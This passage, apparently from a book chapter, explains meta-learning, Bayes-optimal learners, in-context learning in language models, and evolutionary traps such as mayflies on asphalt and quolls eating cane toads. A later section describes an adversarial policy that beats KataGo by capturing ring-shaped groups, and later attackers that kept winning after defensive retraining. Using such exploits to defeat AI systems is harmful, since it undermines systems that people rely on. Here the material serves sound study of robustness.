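6. Start again with two new machines, for 20,000 rounds in all. Then freeze the weights and test the network on machines it has never played.

Because the machines change every round, the network can't do well by always pulling the left one. It has to use the results of its earlier pulls. When the researchers left the reward out of its inputs, its performance fell to chance.

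The frozen network did better than Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one plausible payout probability for each machine, given the results so far, and pulls the machine with the highest draw. It did worse than the Gittins index, which gives each machine a score that includes the benefit of finding out more about it. Duan and colleagues compared the same methods on games of different sizes, and found these average total rewards:

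| Game | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can match or slightly beat the Gittins index in short games because the index is optimal only in an endless game where later rewards count for less. In a game with a fixed end, a trained network can do better by exploiting sooner, as *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains.

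In the largest game, the network fell well behind. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it then matched that method. So the network could play that well, but the outer loop's reinforcement learning hadn't found the right weights.

The outer loop also has settings that somebody must choose. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and one other setting, and reported the average of the best five. Each combination took 20,000 rounds of 100 pulls, so it took 200 million pulls in all to produce a player for a game of 100 pulls.

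### How much to explore

Suppose a player knows that the left machine pays 60% of the time and has never tried the right one, whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The right machine's expected payout on the next pull is only 0.5. But if it pays, the probability that it will pay again rises to 2/3, and the player can stay with it. If it doesn't, the player can go back to the left machine. Trying the right machine first gives an expected total of 1.78 over three pulls, compared with 1.80 for staying on the left, and 2.43 over four pulls, compared with 2.40. The player should therefore try the right machine only if at least four pulls remain.

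Like a step of thinking, an exploratory pull lowers the immediate reward to improve later choices. How much to explore is a decision about how to decide, and calculating the answer means going through every possible record of future wins and losses. With two unknown machines and 100 pulls, there are about 4.4 million such records. By a similar count, the network that Wang and colleagues used has only about 10,000 weights.

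Nobody does this calculation while the trained network is playing. During training, step 5 credits an early exploratory pull with the later rewards it made possible, so weights that lead to the right amount of exploration get more reward. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes exploration as implicit in the goal of maximizing reward over a whole series of attempts.

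In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each round had one machine that always paid 5 and nine that always paid 1. An eleventh machine paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which machine paid 5. Its average payout was 0.55, well below the average of 1.4 from pulling one of the others at random. The network still learned to pull the eleventh machine once and then the best machine for the remaining four turns, which gives 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. Searching through the ten machines one by one gives an average of 11.

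The inner loop can adjust its own learning rate. When payout probabilities changed quickly in some rounds and slowly in others, the network gave more weight to recent results in the fast rounds, although its own wins and losses were the only sign of which kind of round it was in.

### Why training on many tasks produces a Bayesian learner

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such training should lead to Bayes-optimal learning, the best possible learning for tasks drawn from a known distribution. Suppose that in every round of training, a program draws a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the network predicts each toss from the previous ones. The loss is logarithmic, as in amortized inference.

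Suppose training includes a million coins, with every bias equally likely. On average, 200,000 of them will give three heads in the first four tosses, because all five possible numbers of heads are equally likely. Most of these coins favour heads, but some are fair or favour tails and happened to land this way. On the fifth toss, about 133,000 of the 200,000 come up heads, or 4/6. The network can't tell these coins apart after the same four tosses, so it minimizes its average loss by predicting a 4/6 chance of heads.

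Bayes' rule gives exactly this answer. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

Nobody applied Bayes' rule in the training program or in the network. Keeping only the coins that match the tosses so far has the same effect as Bayesian updating, and the loss rewards the network for matching the resulting frequencies.

To make these predictions, the network only has to store the number of heads and tails so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the grid of possible counts, in which heads followed by tails leads to the same point as tails followed by heads.

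A Bayes-optimal slot machine player is, by definition, one that earns the highest average reward over machines drawn from the prior. The outer loop adjusts the network to earn more reward on average over machines drawn from the same distribution. If the network is large enough and the outer loop finds the best possible weights, the network becomes a Bayes-optimal player.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks that were simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. The trained networks matched it almost exactly. Separate training runs differed at first but converged on the same solution.

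They also compared the inner workings of the trained network and the ideal agent. For each task, they trained an extra network to translate the trained network's memory into the statistics that the ideal agent keeps, such as counts of heads and tails, and found that the translated memory led to the same outputs. Translating in the other direction sometimes led to wrong outputs, probably because the trained network doesn't always store equivalent histories the same way. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same count but may leave the network in two different states.

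All 14 tasks were small, with 20 steps each, and the same comparison is impossible when the best behaviour is unknown. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not find it. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on a version of Harlow's task with photographs, 43% of training runs with the best design and settings reached the highest possible score. The successful networks chose correctly from the second trial on, as Harlow's monkeys did.

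### An optimal learner in the wrong place

A Bayes-optimal learner is optimal only for its own distribution of tasks. Suppose that we train a second network on coins from a mint that makes them nearly fair. Their probabilities of heads follow a Beta(50, 50) distribution, which means that about two thirds of them lie between 45% and 55%. The best prediction is then

(heads so far + 50) / (tosses so far + 100),

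as if the network had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails before the first toss. The two ideal learners make these predictions:

| Tosses so far | Trained on coins of every bias | Trained on nearly fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 4 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 20 heads in 20 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 100 heads in 100 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 400 heads in 400 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

After 20 heads in a row, the second learner still puts the chance of heads at only 70/120 = 0.58, though most people would suspect a trick coin. This is right if the coin comes from the mint, where 20 heads in a row would be a coincidence. If the coin has two heads, the learner needs 400 tosses to raise its prediction to 90%. The first learner does much better with a two-headed coin, but it overreacts to short runs of heads when the coins are nearly fair.

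A small change to the training distribution would remove this stubbornness, but better training on the same coins wouldn't, because the learner's reasoning isn't at fault. Suppose that one coin in a hundred comes from the first distribution and the rest come from the mint. The ideal learner for this mixture gives heads a probability of 0.51 after three heads in four flips, just like the stubborn learner, but 0.95 after 20 heads in 20. The few unusual coins in training hardly affect its predictions for ordinary coins, and they let it recognize an unusual one.

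The formulas describe ideal learners, and a real network may do worse on rare cases, as with the smudged test. In training on nearly fair coins, the first 20 tosses all come up heads only about once in 212,000 rounds, so a real network might not even answer 0.58.

A Bayes-optimal learner is also not especially cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents consider only the average reward, and act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. People tend to avoid risk and ambiguity. Many prefer to bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls over a bag with an unknown mixture, although the chance of drawing red may be the same. The paper's proposed changes to meta-training produced agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity.

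### Meta-learned models of human cognition

Psychologists often explain behaviour by comparing it with the best possible inference for a task, which requires them to write down a prior and a likelihood. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give the example of a biologist who has found three members of a new insect species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose that average lengths across species follow a bell curve centred on 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of 13.8 centimetres, a little below the specimens' average because most species are smaller.

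These assumptions are convenient, but nobody knows whether real insects fit them. Binz and colleagues argue that researchers could instead train a network on a large database of insect measurements, and that its predictions would approach the best possible ones without anyone writing down a prior. The same method would work for collections of real decisions that people face.

They also argue that meta-learning makes it easy to study the effect of limited resources, because researchers can restrict the size of the network or the amount of information in its weights. A 2022 study by Binz and three others did this for choices between two options with several features. When the network was given information about which features mattered most, it learned to decide by a single feature. When it was told only whether each feature was good or bad, it learned to weight all of them equally. People in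 follow-up experiments used the same heuristics under the same conditions. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the approach to bandit problems, and according to Binz and colleagues, the resulting model captured human exploration better than alternative models.

Meta-learning may also help explain how people plan. In one laboratory task, a first choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and one of the states gives a reward much more often. If a choice leads to its less common state and a reward follows, a learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would repeat the choice, while a planner would switch to the choice that usually leads to that state. The network of Wang and colleagues switched, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. They warn that this pattern has other possible interpretations.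 Researchers have since proposed a similar division in the brain, where dopamine drives slow changes in connections that train a fast learner in the activity of the prefrontal cortex.

Binz and colleagues admit several drawbacks. A simple Bayesian model gives researchers a formula they can inspect and use to make new predictions, whereas a trained network gives them only its behaviour and a large set of weights. Outside simple cases, researchers also have no way to verify that the network has found the best solution, and Binz and colleagues cite a study in which it hadn't.

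Another worry is that the approach can fit too much. If a meta-learned model can stand in for any Bayesian model, as its proponents argue, a good fit to human data is weak evidence unless the researchers chose the training tasks and network size before seeing the data. Dobromir Rahnev's warning about researchers repeatedly revising their assumptions about mental limits also applies here.

Some meta-trained networks do not learn like people. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues compared people with trained networks on tasks that followed simple abstract rules and on similar tasks that did not. People did better on the rule-based tasks, but the networks did worse on them, even when trained only on those tasks. The networks behaved more like people after the researchers also trained them to reproduce people's verbal descriptions of the tasks, which suggests that practice on the tasks alone leaves out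 something important about human learning.

This research describes the finished learner, not the process that produced it. Binz and colleagues leave open how much of the human outer loop is evolution, childhood development or practice with a particular task. A network that behaves like a person is therefore evidence that such behaviour suits the training tasks, but not that people acquired it by a similar process.

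### In-context learning in language models

In all of these experiments, researchers designed the tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can also arise unintentionally when a learner with limited memory trains on one long stream of data. Its memory must repeatedly return to some earlier state, and the stretches between returns act like separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn.

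Language models may be an example. During training, they predict the next word in a huge number of documents that differ in language, subject, style and format. To predict well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading from the first few words or sentences, just as the coin network has to work out the bias from the first few tosses. The weights no longer change after training, but a model given a few solved examples in its prompt can often solve another problem of the same kind. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the term to cases such as learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt.

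Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested language models on biased coins. Before seeing any tosses, the models often had biased expectations. As the prompt included more tosses, their predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and the remaining errors came mainly from badly calibrated priors rather than faulty updating. The coin example would lead us to expect roughly this from a learner whose prior comes from text rather than coin tosses.

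The models also gave more weight to the tosses than to an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Whether that counts against Bayesian updating depends on how reliable the statement is. Suppose a user says that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, then shows 20 tosses with six heads. A learner certain of the statement should still predict 0.70, but one that treats it as equivalent to ten earlier tosses, seven of them heads, should predict 13/30, or about 0.43.

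*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's prediction error into two parts. The Bayes gap measures how far the model is from the best possible learner. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the best learner would have, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Averaged over coins of every bias, the posterior variance after t tosses is 1/(6(t + 2)), which is 0.028 after four tosses and 0.0016 after 100. Researchers can use this division to measure models against the best learner, but a poor model can have a large Bayes gap, so the division alone does not support the title's claim for ordinary language models.

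Other researchers describe in-context learning as gradient descent or linear regression inside the network, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that under certain conditions, including squared-error loss and fixed features, adapting to a context is equivalent to a standard form of regression. These descriptions need not conflict with the Bayesian one. For coins of every bias, the Bayesian prediction p changes after each toss according to

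p ← p + (x − p) / (t + 3),

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and t is the number of earlier tosses. This is the kind of error correction that the rat used in the maze, with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 as the tosses accumulate. An experimenter who watched only the predictions could call the learner Bayesian or error-correcting and be right both times.

The descriptions differ when the updates don't fit any sensible prior. With independent tosses, for example, a Bayesian gives the same prediction after heads-heads-tails as after tails-heads-heads. A language model whose prediction depended on the order would be making a mistake about coins, but the same dependence might be reasonable for text, where order nearly always matters. A defender of the Bayesian view can therefore explain almost any single deviation by proposing an unusual prior. To test the view, researchers have to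 estimate a model's prior from one set of prompts and then use it to predict the model's answers to others.

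## Inherited defaults in changed environments: animals and people

A network trained on nearly fair coins reasons well but gives poor answers about a two-headed coin. Inherited defaults can fail in the same way. Each one spread because it worked in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which selection favoured it, and animals can keep inheriting it after those conditions have gone. A trait that raised fitness in the ancestral environment but lowers it in the present one is called a mismatch.

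Animals mostly choose by cues, such as the colour of a mate or the glint of water, because they can't directly observe which choice will leave them more offspring. When people suddenly alter an environment, a formerly reliable cue can stop predicting a good outcome. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) call this an evolutionary trap. An ecological trap is the special case in which the cue leads animals to choose a poor habitat. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the worst option because it now has the cues that used to mark the best one.

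### What an outdated threshold loses

Signal detection theory shows how much worse an inherited rule performs when conditions change. In an invented example, a predator eats frogs, some of which are poisonous. Each frog has a warning score that combines its colour, smell and warts. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless frogs and 2 for poisonous ones. Because the curves overlap, no rule based on the score is always right.

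The predator inherits a threshold t and eats every frog that scores below it. A harmless frog adds 1 to its fitness, a poisonous one subtracts L, and refusing a frog changes nothing. If a share π of the frogs are poisonous, the average gain per frog is

(1 − π) · Φ(t) − π · L · Φ(t − 2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The best threshold is the score at which eating a frog neither gains nor loses anything on average:

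t* = 1 + ½ · ln[(1 − π) / (πL)]

Suppose selection set the threshold when 5% of frogs were poisonous and a poisonous meal subtracted 5. The best threshold was then 1.67, and the table shows how that threshold performs after the environment changes.

| Conditions | Best threshold | Gain per frog with the inherited threshold | Gain with the best threshold | Loss from the outdated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
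| Ancestral: 5% poisonous, L = 5 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| More poisonous frogs: 30%, L = 5 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Stronger poison: 5%, L = 50 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Both changes: 30%, L = 50 | −0.53 | −4.88 | 0.12 | 5.00 |

The inherited rule accepts 95% of harmless frogs and 37% of poisonous ones, which was sensible when poisonous frogs were few and mild. If they become both more common and more toxic, the damage is far greater than the sum of the two separate effects, because the expected harm from poison depends on how common it is multiplied by how strong it is. Updating the threshold would undo only some of the damage, since even a perfectly adjusted predator has to refuse 70% of the harmless frogs to stay safe and gains only 0.12 per frog in the last row.

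In all four rows, the score still separates harmless frogs from poisonous ones, so moving the threshold repairs the rule. Now suppose that 30% of frogs are poisonous, L is 5, and the poisonous frogs score 0 on average, like the harmless ones. No threshold does better than refusing every frog. If the poisonous frogs score −2 on average, and so look more like food than the harmless ones do, the inherited threshold loses 0.83 per frog. A choosier predator that accepts only scores below −1 loses even more, 1.15 per frog, because it refuses most harmless frogs and still eats most poisonous ones. This is a severe trap in Robertson and Blumstein's sense.

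### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads

The best-known evolutionary trap is also one of the least thoroughly measured. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz placed four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and one stayed on while ants bit its genitals. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), none left until the researchers removed it.

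Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the bottles' colour and to light reflecting from small bumps on the glass, which resembles the reflection from pits on the beetle's back. Rangers later saw dozens of males trying to mate with orange road equipment, which suggests that colour matters. But the bottle trial was tiny, and it didn't compare bottles with real females or measure how many matings the population lost. The population may have lost few, since most of the beetles' range had no bottles.

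The evidence on mayflies is much better. Females lay their eggs on water, but every year they also lay them on dry asphalt, where all the eggs die. Each female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) proposed in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* that the cue is polarized light. Smooth, dark surfaces, whether water or tar, reflect light that vibrates mainly horizontally.

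To test this, they laid sheets of material measuring one metre by two on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest, changed their order at random, and counted the mayflies landing on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds. The sheets were all black, white or grey, so that colour couldn't influence the choice. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Test | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
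|---|---|---|
| May 1996, 14 counts | 530 | shiny white plastic 10, aluminium foil 4 |
| June 1996, 10 counts | 217 | slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| May 1997, 5 counts | 241 | matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

The mayflies did not land on the shiny foil or the matt black cloth, so neither shininess nor darkness alone attracted them. The slightly shiny cloth, which polarized light weakly, attracted a few. Kriska and colleagues also measured the sheets' temperatures and found no differences that could explain the results.

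One misleading cue can lead insects to another. In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly*, Szaz, Horváth and colleagues (2015) studied a bridge over the Danube. Female mayflies fly upstream before laying, which makes up for the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. The bridge interrupts the river's trail of polarized light, and its lamps draw the females upwards. The asphalt under the lamps polarizes their light as water would. About 99% of the dead mayflies on the road were female. In a separate test over the river, a horizontally polarized lamp attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as an unpolarized lamp of the same intensity.

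### Teaching quolls to refuse toads

Australians released cane toads on the east coast in 1935 to control pests, and the toads have since spread across the north. Their poison is unlike anything in native frogs. The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial predator, attacks them as it would any large frog, and several quoll populations died out soon after toads arrived.

The standard remedy uses conditioned taste aversion, animals' tendency to avoid a food that has made them ill. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, gave 31 young captive quolls a small dead toad containing a drug that causes nausea. Another 31 quolls received no training. The researchers put radio collars on all the quolls and released them where toads lived.

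| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Daily apparent survival, females | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Daily apparent survival, males | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Known deaths from toads, females | 0 | 0 |
| Known deaths from toads, males | 2 | 5 |

Apparent survival counts animals that permanently leave the area as lost, so true survival was probably higher. The training seems to have helped males, who attack toads more readily. The evidence that it helped females is weaker, because toads are not known to have killed any female in either group, although the cause of several deaths remained uncertain. The two trained males that died had practised on toads weighing under two grams and then attacked large ones. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the size, sound and movement of a large toad may have overridden the aversion.

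*Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes an unsuccessful attempt to train whole wild quoll populations to avoid toads in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Researchers put out training baits for three populations before toads arrived and left four others alone. Quoll numbers fell by 65% in the untreated populations and by 94% in the treated ones. The baits clearly didn't protect the quolls, but this isn't good evidence that they harmed them, because the researchers had not assigned the populations at random. The drug dose may have been too low, and most animals in the trials lost their aversion within 120 days.

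Some quolls refuse toads without any training. In *Get smart*, Kelly and Phillips (2017) found that quolls from the few populations surviving among toads avoid them, while many quolls from toad-free areas attack. When the two researchers crossed toad-averse quolls with naive ones, most of the offspring would not touch a toad's leg, according to Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads*. This suggests that the aversion is inherited. Researchers at the University of Melbourne had long suspected this, because the poison enters the blood through the lining of the mouth and few quolls survive a first bite to learn from it.

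### What a claim about people has to show

*Evolution of the polycrisis* observes that researchers have mostly used "trap" for animals and "mismatch" for people, although the idea is the same. Its examples include people eating too much sugar and seabirds that can't tell plastic from plankton.

A claim of mismatch has three parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The ancestral environment had the features that the claim assumes.
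2. Selection favoured the trait because of those features.
3. The trait now lowers fitness, and the change in environment is the reason.

There is strong evidence that Australia had no cane toads before 1935, that large frogs were food for quolls, and that quolls now die with toad poison in their blood. Similar claims about people are harder to support because early human behaviour left few traces and researchers can't release people into an altered habitat.

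The evidence that people inherit a taste for sugar is unusually good for a claim about behaviour. Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids before they learn anything about food. Cats and several other mammals that eat almost only meat have lost a working sweet receptor, which suggests that selection preserves the receptor where sweetness leads to useful food. For our ancestors that food was mainly fruit and honey. The increase in sugar supply since then has had measurable effects. When Britain ended sugar rationing in 1953, average consumption nearly doubled. Economists reported in 2024 that people who spent roughly their first thousand days under rationing had about a third less risk of type 2 diabetes decades later.

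The evidence shows damage to health much more clearly than it shows fewer descendants, because type 2 diabetes usually appears after people have had their children. Honey was plentiful in some places, and the Hadza of Tanzania still eat a lot of it, so we shouldn't assume that all our ancestors rarely tasted sugar.

One disputed claim is that people cooperate with strangers in anonymous encounters because early humans lived in small groups, where nearly every partner would return, and so evolved to cooperate by default. Bear and Rand's model of intuition and deliberation shows how much such a default could lose. Suppose cooperating reduces the payoff by c = 1, and deliberating reduces it by a random amount, uniformly distributed between 0 and d = 1. If the share of repeated games is 0.9, selection favours deliberating only when it reduces the payoff by 0.1 or less. If the share then falls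 to 0.3, the best threshold is 0.7, and keeping the old one loses an average of (0.7 − 0.1)² / 2 = 0.18 per interaction.

Critics such as Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich doubt the first part of the claim, because foragers also met people they would probably never see again. They add that people already cooperate more when they expect to meet again, so the default must respond to the difference. The third part is uncertain too, because kindness to strangers may earn someone a reputation that makes up for the loss. The weak effects of time pressure in cooperation experiments don't settle the matter.

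Some defaults also become outdated within one life. Bhui and colleagues report that children who grow up in hostile homes become quicker to detect threats, and remain quicker long after they move to another household. In terms of the frog example, their threshold was set for a dangerous environment, and in a safe one it produces false alarms. Researchers can observe both environments directly, which they can't do for our distant ancestors.

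### Are these just stories?

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists were too ready to accept plausible stories about what a trait was for. The idea of evolutionary mismatch seems to make such stories even easier to accept, because a theorist can call a behaviour an adaptation if it works well and say it used to be one if it works badly.

Human fatness shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trait is an evolutionary mismatch. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured people who stored fat easily. John Speakman later argued that famines killed too few people of breeding age to have had this effect. He suggested instead that once our ancestors had less to fear from predators, selection against fatness weakened and genes for it spread by chance. Both explanations fit the fact that many people now gain weight easily, but only Neel's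 is a mismatch in the strict sense, because in Speakman's, selection never favoured easy weight gain.

These explanations can be tested because they lead to different predictions about genes. If famine favoured fatness, the gene variants linked to higher body weight should show signs of past selection. Speakman and a colleague looked for such signs in 2016 and found few, which counts against Neel's proposal.

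The threshold calculation also limits what a theorist can claim. If poison becomes more common and nothing else changes, the inherited rule must err by accepting too much. A theorist who commits in advance to the old and new frequencies therefore predicts at least the direction of the error. Those frequencies are known for quolls, but they are guesses for most claims about human social behaviour, and a theorist who can adjust them after seeing the data has predicted nothing. Many of those claims can fairly be criticised as storytelling, but that criticism doesn't apply to the toads or the mayflies.

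### Which populations recover

*Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses how native species can adjust to an invader through evolution or learning. Learning is faster but requires a mistake that the animal survives and can connect with its cause. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) set up such a mistake for wild freshwater crocodiles. They placed 2,395 baits along four gorge systems, using toad carcasses with the poison removed and a nausea-inducing chemical added. The crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken.

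Learned caution can extend to harmless food. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, compared rainbow fish that live alongside cane toads with fish that had never met them. The first group was reluctant to attack toad tadpoles, but it also attacked fewer native tadpoles. The inexperienced fish learned to avoid toad tadpoles after repeated exposure, and also became wary of tadpoles in general. We would expect this from the frog example, since a lower threshold protects against poison but means missing some good meals.

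According to the abstract of *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall below a critical size before the animals adapt. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, one animal in a hundred inherits a refusal to eat toads and passes it on unchanged. Refusers leave an average of 1.5 offspring each. Eating toads kills nine in ten of the others before they breed, so they average 0.15.

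| Generation | Toad-eaters | Refusers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,485 | 150 | 1,635 |
| 2 | 223 | 225 | 448 |
| 3 | 33 | 338 | 371 |
| 4 | 5 | 506 | 511 |

This population recovers, but one that starts with 1,000 animals falls to 37, and a drought or a run of bad luck could then wipe it out. A slower change is much safer. If toads at first killed only three in ten of the toad-eaters, the toad-eaters would still leave an average of 1.05 offspring each, so the population would not shrink. After about 13 generations, half of the population would refuse toads, which would prepare it for worse conditions. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) also finds, in a more detailed model, that rapid evolution can save many populations. In that model, traps are more likely to cause extinction when an existing habitat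 gets worse than when people add the trap to the landscape.

Toads have affected even closely related lizards differently. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, yellow-spotted monitor lizards declined by more than 90% after toads arrived and remain rare where toads live. Lace monitors also suffer when toads first arrive, but are common at many sites that toads colonized long ago.

Recovery also depends on whether an animal can still use some cue to tell good choices from bad ones. A toad smells and tastes different from a native frog, so a quoll can learn to tell them apart, or its descendants can evolve to. Mayflies may have other cues to distinguish a road from a river, but they have little opportunity to learn them. An adult of the Danube species swarms for a few hours, lays once and dies by the next morning, before its eggs could have hatched. Evolution could still favour females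 that respond to something besides polarized light. In the meantime, changing the road is easier, since Kriska and colleagues found that mayflies ignored its lighter and rougher patches.

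## Trained networks outside their training distribution

Researchers can let a trained network compute for longer on an input unlike anything in its training, which they cannot do with a mayfly that mistakes a shiny road for water. This lets them test whether the extra computation corrects a default that fails. Only experiments can answer this, because the training loss gives no guarantee about cases that training never produced. The results depend largely on whether the extra computation still relies on whatever made the default fail.

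### When the simulator doesn't match the data

In amortized inference, a network trains only on data that its simulator can produce. A simulator is misspecified if it differs from the process that generated the real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) measured the effects of misspecification on the task of estimating two unknown averages, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The researchers trained a network on one version of the simulator, then changed the prior, the noise or other parts by varying amounts. The network's error was low on data that matched its training and higher on data that didn't.

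An invented example shows two separate errors that can occur. A kitchen scale's readings vary around an object's true weight with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the objects people weigh average 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. Someone weighs a 100-gram object ten times and sees 100 every time, but types one of the readings as 1,000. The simulator doesn't include typing mistakes.

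The ten readings average 190 grams, and Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 189.9 grams with a standard deviation of 0.3. This estimate is wrong by 90 grams, but the standard deviation doesn't reflect the error because in this model it depends only on the number of readings. A network that matched this calculation exactly would make the same mistake. A real network might return a different number, because it was never trained on readings like these.

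*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, warns about this second error. The network's output can drift away from the model's posterior and instead reflect the network's training data and built-in tendencies. Its stated uncertainty may then not correspond to any consistent use of Bayes' rule.

More computation can remove only the second error. MCMC works from the model's likelihood, so with enough steps it would return 189.9 grams regardless of the network's output. It can't do better than that, because it also assumes that nobody mistypes a reading. Ordinary MCMC can't be used as a check when nobody can write down a likelihood.

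Correcting the first error requires changing the assumptions. According to *BayesFlow 2*, the simplest solution is sometimes to let the simulator produce occasional outliers and train the network on those too. The network loses some accuracy but can tolerate far more bad data. In the example, suppose each reading has a 1% chance of being a random number between 0 and 2,000. Under Bayes' rule, the 1,000 is then almost certainly one of these random numbers, and the estimate is 100 grams with a standard deviation of 0.33. This protects against typing mistakes, but not against a scale that always reads 5 grams too high.

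O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, try to learn the mismatch from the real data. Their method needs several real observations, but not the right answers for them, and it did better than earlier methods on several measures. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) presents a method specifically for outliers. It also cites a recent review that lists misspecification among the most urgent open problems in Bayesian computation.

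A network can also discard the evidence that something is wrong. In the experiment with two averages, one part of the network compressed each data set into a few numbers. Two numbers are enough to estimate two averages, but when the network kept only two, the researchers couldn't detect that the noise had changed. Keeping more numbers could reveal the change. For example, the scale's readings can have the same average whether they fall between 90 and 110 or between 99 and 101, so the average alone can't show that the scale has become ten times less precise.

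### A ring of stones that beats Go programs

In the board game Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The trained program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it.

KataGo, like AlphaZero, combines a trained network with search. The attack can succeed even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move, which means it examines roughly ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

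Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search misses the danger until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. A search that considered three moves at every turn would have to follow about 14 million lines of play to look 15 moves ahead. Jones found that search and training could replace each other at a steady rate in Hex, but his programs played others of the same kind, and none was looking for positions the others had never learned to judge.

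KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker, adapted to the improved network of December 2023, won 65% of games against it when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developers added positions from that attacker too, but another adapted attacker won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, which used 65,536 visits per move. Because both the attackers and the networks differed, comparing the two figures doesn't show the effect of search.

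Both win rates are lower than the rate against the network without defensive training, so the defence made attacks harder. But each new attacker used a slightly different ring, and human players would easily handle all of these positions. Training on more examples corrected the network's judgement of the shapes it practised on, although it remained vulnerable to similar shapes. These results are for networks from 2024 and earlier, and later versions of KataGo may resist such attacks better.

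An opponent also changes when a default is worthwhile. The break-even example assumed that unfamiliar cases turn up at a fixed rate, but an opponent who can choose the cases can make every one unfamiliar, and the default then fails each time. The computation to find the weakness is also done offline, and once somebody has found it, others can exploit it repeatedly.

### Old answers to altered puzzles

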